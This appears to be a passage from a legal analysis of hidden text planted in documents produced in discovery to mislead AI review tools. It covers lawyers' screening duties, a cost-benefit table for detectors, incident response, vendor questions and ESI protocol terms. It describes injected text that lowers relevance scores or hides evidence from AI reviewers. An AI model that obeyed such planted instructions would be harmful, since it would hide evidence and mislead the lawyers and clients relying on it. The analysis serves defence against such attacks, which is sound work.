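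A client may also find it hard to reopen a case after losing it. Under Federal Rule 60(b), a judge can set aside a judgment because of new evidence or an opponent's fraud, but the request must come within a year. New evidence counts only if reasonable diligence wouldn't have uncovered it in time to seek a new trial, so a document that was in the client's own review database throughout the case will rarely qualify. Fraud is the more promising ground, but the client would have to show that the opponent was responsible for the planted text.

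### Whether failing to screen is a breach today

Lawyers have had public warnings about planted text since 2025, and Judge Spader specifically mentioned an opponent's production in August 2026. Spader also wrote, in a passage Berman quotes, that "competence and caution have always been intertwined". Bush and Gray say that failing to screen inputs or verify important outputs "may implicate" the competence and supervision rules. Holland & Hart suggest checking metadata, document styles and the text layers of PDFs.

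Some checks also take only about a minute. According to Bush and Gray, selecting all the text in a document or pasting it elsewhere as plain text can reveal hidden words. A lawyer would find it hard to explain to a client why nobody did this for the most important document in the case.

However, these warnings come from a trial judge and law firms, and "may implicate" is a cautious phrase. There is no reported discovery case, so a lawyer who didn't screen can argue that the danger was still hypothetical. Pasting text doesn't work for 100,000 files, and the detectors that could handle that many either raise many false alarms or have had little testing on ordinary business documents. Rule 1.1 requires only what is reasonably necessary, and the federal discovery rules require costs to be proportionate to the case.

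Negligence law offers a rough way to weigh these arguments, which is to compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a screen finds 84% of planted text and raises 530 false alarms, about the figures for the cheaper Claude model on contracts. At a minute per alarm and 300 dollars an hour, checking them costs about 2,700 dollars, not counting the software. Let $p$ be the chance that the production contains planted text, $q$ the chance that the text would hide important evidence from the tool, and $h$ the cost to the client of losing that evidence. The screen is worth its cost if

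$$0.84 \times p \times q \times h > 2700$$

| Chance of planted text ($p$) | Easily misled model ($q$ = 75%) | Resistant model ($q$ = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Worthwhile above about 430,000 dollars | Above about 3.2 million dollars |
| 1 in 1,000 | Above about 4.3 million dollars | Above about 32 million dollars |

Nobody knows $p$ for lawsuits, so these are only illustrations. They suggest that screening could easily be worthwhile in a large commercial case but hard to justify in a small employment dispute, especially if the lawyer uses a resistant model.

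A lawyer who doesn't run a detector on every incoming file probably isn't breaking the rules today, at least in an ordinary case. Ignoring a vendor's warning about a file, or quoting a document in a motion without opening the original, would be harder to defend. So would using a tool in a major case without finding out whether it reads hidden text. The standard could rise quickly after a single well-publicised discovery case, or once somebody shows that a detector works well on email.

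### What to do after finding planted text

The legal team should keep the produced file and the records of the review unchanged, and test only copies. Bush and Gray recommend a plan that also covers isolating the tool, telling the right people in the organisation, and giving any notice that the law, a contract, a regulator or an insurer requires. If the tool only scores documents, pausing the review of that production may be enough. If the tool can send messages or open other files, someone should cut off its access at once. Lawyers may forget to notify their insurer, and late notice can put their cover at risk.

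The client also needs to know about the planted text, because Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients reasonably informed and the client may have to decide whether to pay for a motion. If the team has already relied on a corrupted result, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) may also apply. It requires a lawyer to tell a current client about a material error, including one that is reasonably likely to harm the client. Missing well-hidden text may not be such an error, but a lawyer who doesn't tell the client about it is taking a risk.

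The lawyer usually writes to the other side next. The letter should identify the file, ask who kept it, request the original and any earlier versions, and demand that the other side preserve every version. It shouldn't accuse anyone yet, because an outsider may have written the text for an unrelated reason. Rule 37(a) requires a good-faith attempt to resolve the matter before a motion to compel. But if the lawyer has real reason to fear that somebody will destroy the earlier versions, the lawyer may need to ask the judge for a preservation order first.

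Most lawyers won't have to report an opposing lawyer to the bar straight away. Rule 8.3 applies when a lawyer knows of a violation that raises a substantial question about another lawyer's honesty or fitness, and it doesn't override client confidentiality. Hidden text alone rarely establishes such a violation. Some states also forbid threatening disciplinary charges to gain an advantage in a civil case, so the letter should stick to the evidence.

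A search for planted text may instead turn up something the opponent forgot to remove, such as a comment from its lawyer. Under Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who knows or should know that the other side sent a document or electronic information by mistake must promptly tell the sender. Screeners who find what looks like legal advice should stop reading and ask a supervising lawyer what to do.

If the lawyer has already repeated the false information to the court, Rule 3.3 requires them to correct any false statement of material fact, even if they believed it at the time. Rule 26(e) requires parties to correct discovery answers that turn out to be materially wrong.

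The team then has to recheck its work. The natural place to start is with files from the same employee, folder or period, particularly those the tool scored as irrelevant. The team can then move on to the witness outlines, expert reports and settlement advice that relied on the affected summaries. To depose a witness a second time, it needs the other side's agreement or the judge's permission.

### Questions for vendors and terms for the ESI protocol

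Bush and Gray advise asking vendors how a tool separates instructions from documents, how it cleans its input, and whether they have tested it against indirect injection. Sheehan and Solwa advise legal teams to keep logs of prompts and outputs that nobody can alter, so it is worth checking that the product allows this. For a review tool, a lawyer could usefully ask:

- What text does the model receive, and does the product remove or flag words that a reader can't see?
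- Which model will read these documents, and how much notice will customers get before it changes?
- Has the vendor tested planted text that tries to lower a document's score, and how often did it work?
- How many clean emails and contracts does the detector flag?
- Can customers see the flagged passage, and how long does the vendor keep the record?
- What can the tool do besides return an answer?
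- Will the vendor tell customers if it finds a flaw that may have affected past reviews?

Vendors may find the question about lowering scores the hardest to answer, because published experiments have mostly been about raising them. A vague reply is a reason to test the tool or check more of its results by hand, though it doesn't prove that the product is unsafe. Keeping the vendor's answers would also help the lawyer show later that the choice of tool was reasonable.

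An ESI protocol can address the producing party's side of the problem. There is no well-known public clause on planted text, although one may exist in a protocol on some court's docket. Vendors' published advice mostly covers other matters. Feeney's *ESI Protocols in the Age of AI* (2025) suggests that the parties agree on where they will use AI, how open they will be about it and how they will defend the results. Relativity's *Drawing Conclusions Negotiating AI in Your ESI Protocols*, an illustrated story about a mock negotiation, ends with a longer list of questions, none of them about planted text.

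The most detailed recent protocol comes from hair relaxer litigation in an Illinois federal court. As ComplexDiscovery describes it, the April 2026 agreement with one defendant, RNA Corporation, requires reviewers to label a sample of at least 2,500 documents without seeing the model's predictions. It sets 80% recall as the presumptive benchmark and requires the company to preserve its final review criteria. These terms test the producing party's own review, so they wouldn't help a receiving party whose tool had misread the documents.

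Besides promising that they have added no text and will disclose any hidden instructions they know of, the parties could agree to these terms:

- Neither party will remove hidden text from a file before producing it, unless the text is privileged and the party says that it has removed something.
- If the receiving party identifies a suspicious file, the producing party will supply the original and any surviving earlier versions within a fixed number of days.
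- The clause doesn't limit the judge's power to impose sanctions.

Negotiating such terms early is better, because judges tend to hold parties to what they agreed. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (June 2026), a federal court in California applied the disclosure terms in the parties' existing protocol to a review that used Relativity's AI tool, and refused to order more disclosure.

### Whether a party must disclose its review criteria

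When parties negotiate the use of AI in an ESI protocol, they often also discuss whether the producing party must show its opponent the review criteria. Parties routinely exchange search terms, but US courts usually protect lawyers' instructions to human reviewers as work product. Review criteria for an AI model partly resemble both.

In *GenAI Prompts in eDiscovery*, published online in July 2026, Emory and Grossman argue that courts should ordinarily not force parties to disclose their prompts. They reason that lawyers test and rewrite the criteria in a good prompt against the documents in the case, so the final version can reflect the lawyers' investigation, opinions and strategy.

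eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Prompts in eDiscovery* (2026) describes an invented healthcare fraud case. The defence lawyers start with review criteria that repeat the plaintiff's request. After interviewing witnesses, they add an instruction to look for messages supporting Marcus Chen, an employee who had raised concerns. They then ask for executives' messages about profit margins, because financial pressure could suggest a motive for fraud, and exclude messages about an unrelated supplier's financial troubles. According to ComplexDiscovery, the plaintiff would still receive the responsive documents, but disclosing the criteria would reveal what the lawyers had learned and what worried them.

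Emory and Grossman also predict that routine disclosure would make productions worse, because lawyers would write generic criteria that revealed nothing. Something similar happened with technology-assisted review (TAR), older software that learns from documents lawyers have labelled. Some parties avoided it because opponents demanded so much information about how they had trained it.

Mack and Robinson (2026), in *EDRM Project and Advisory Council Leaders Author Groundbreaking Paper*, describe three levels of proposed protection: strong for final criteria, stronger for drafts, and little or none for criteria that merely copy the opponent's request. A judge could examine the criteria privately if the results showed serious gaps or suggested intentional bias. In most cases, Emory and Grossman would have the producing party validate its review by sampling the results, reporting recall and precision,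 and looking for kinds of documents it might have missed.

Two earlier rulings support them in part. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) and *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), federal judges in California treated lawyers' prompts as opinion work product, the most strongly protected kind. But those lawyers were investigating how a chatbot behaved, not reviewing documents for production.

The case for disclosing the review instructions starts with their resemblance to search terms. Both determine which documents the other side gets, and a badly written instruction can exclude relevant ones. In Relativity's mock negotiation, the plaintiffs' lawyer worries about "garbage in, garbage out" and asks to see the criteria. Overall recall may look fine even if one instruction wrongly excludes a small but important group of emails, and someone reading the criteria might spot the mistake immediately.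 Courts encouraged considerable openness when TAR was new, and ComplexDiscovery expects that some judges may again prefer disclosure to statistics.

Supporters of disclosure can also cite *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, in which a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party in May 2026 to produce its expert witness's AI prompts. Favro explains in *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts* that the judge treated the prompts as part of the expert's method and didn't consider whether work-product protection applied, so the ruling offers only limited support for disclosing lawyers' criteria. Arnold & Porter reports in *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) that the district court has put the order on hold while it considers an objection.

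Emory and Grossman have the better argument about criteria that reveal a lawyer's theory of the case, but their compromise depends on the requesting party getting good information about the results. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* didn't get that information. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, an alert from the law firm Paul Hastings, report that the judge refused to order LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency in the production. Two days later, another judge in the same court ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked not responsive.

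If courts protect the criteria and also follow *Schulte* on the metrics, a requesting party may have no good way to tell whether the review worked. The parties in Relativity's story avoid this by agreeing that the requesting side will suggest criteria, the producing side will consider them when writing its own, and both will see the validation results.
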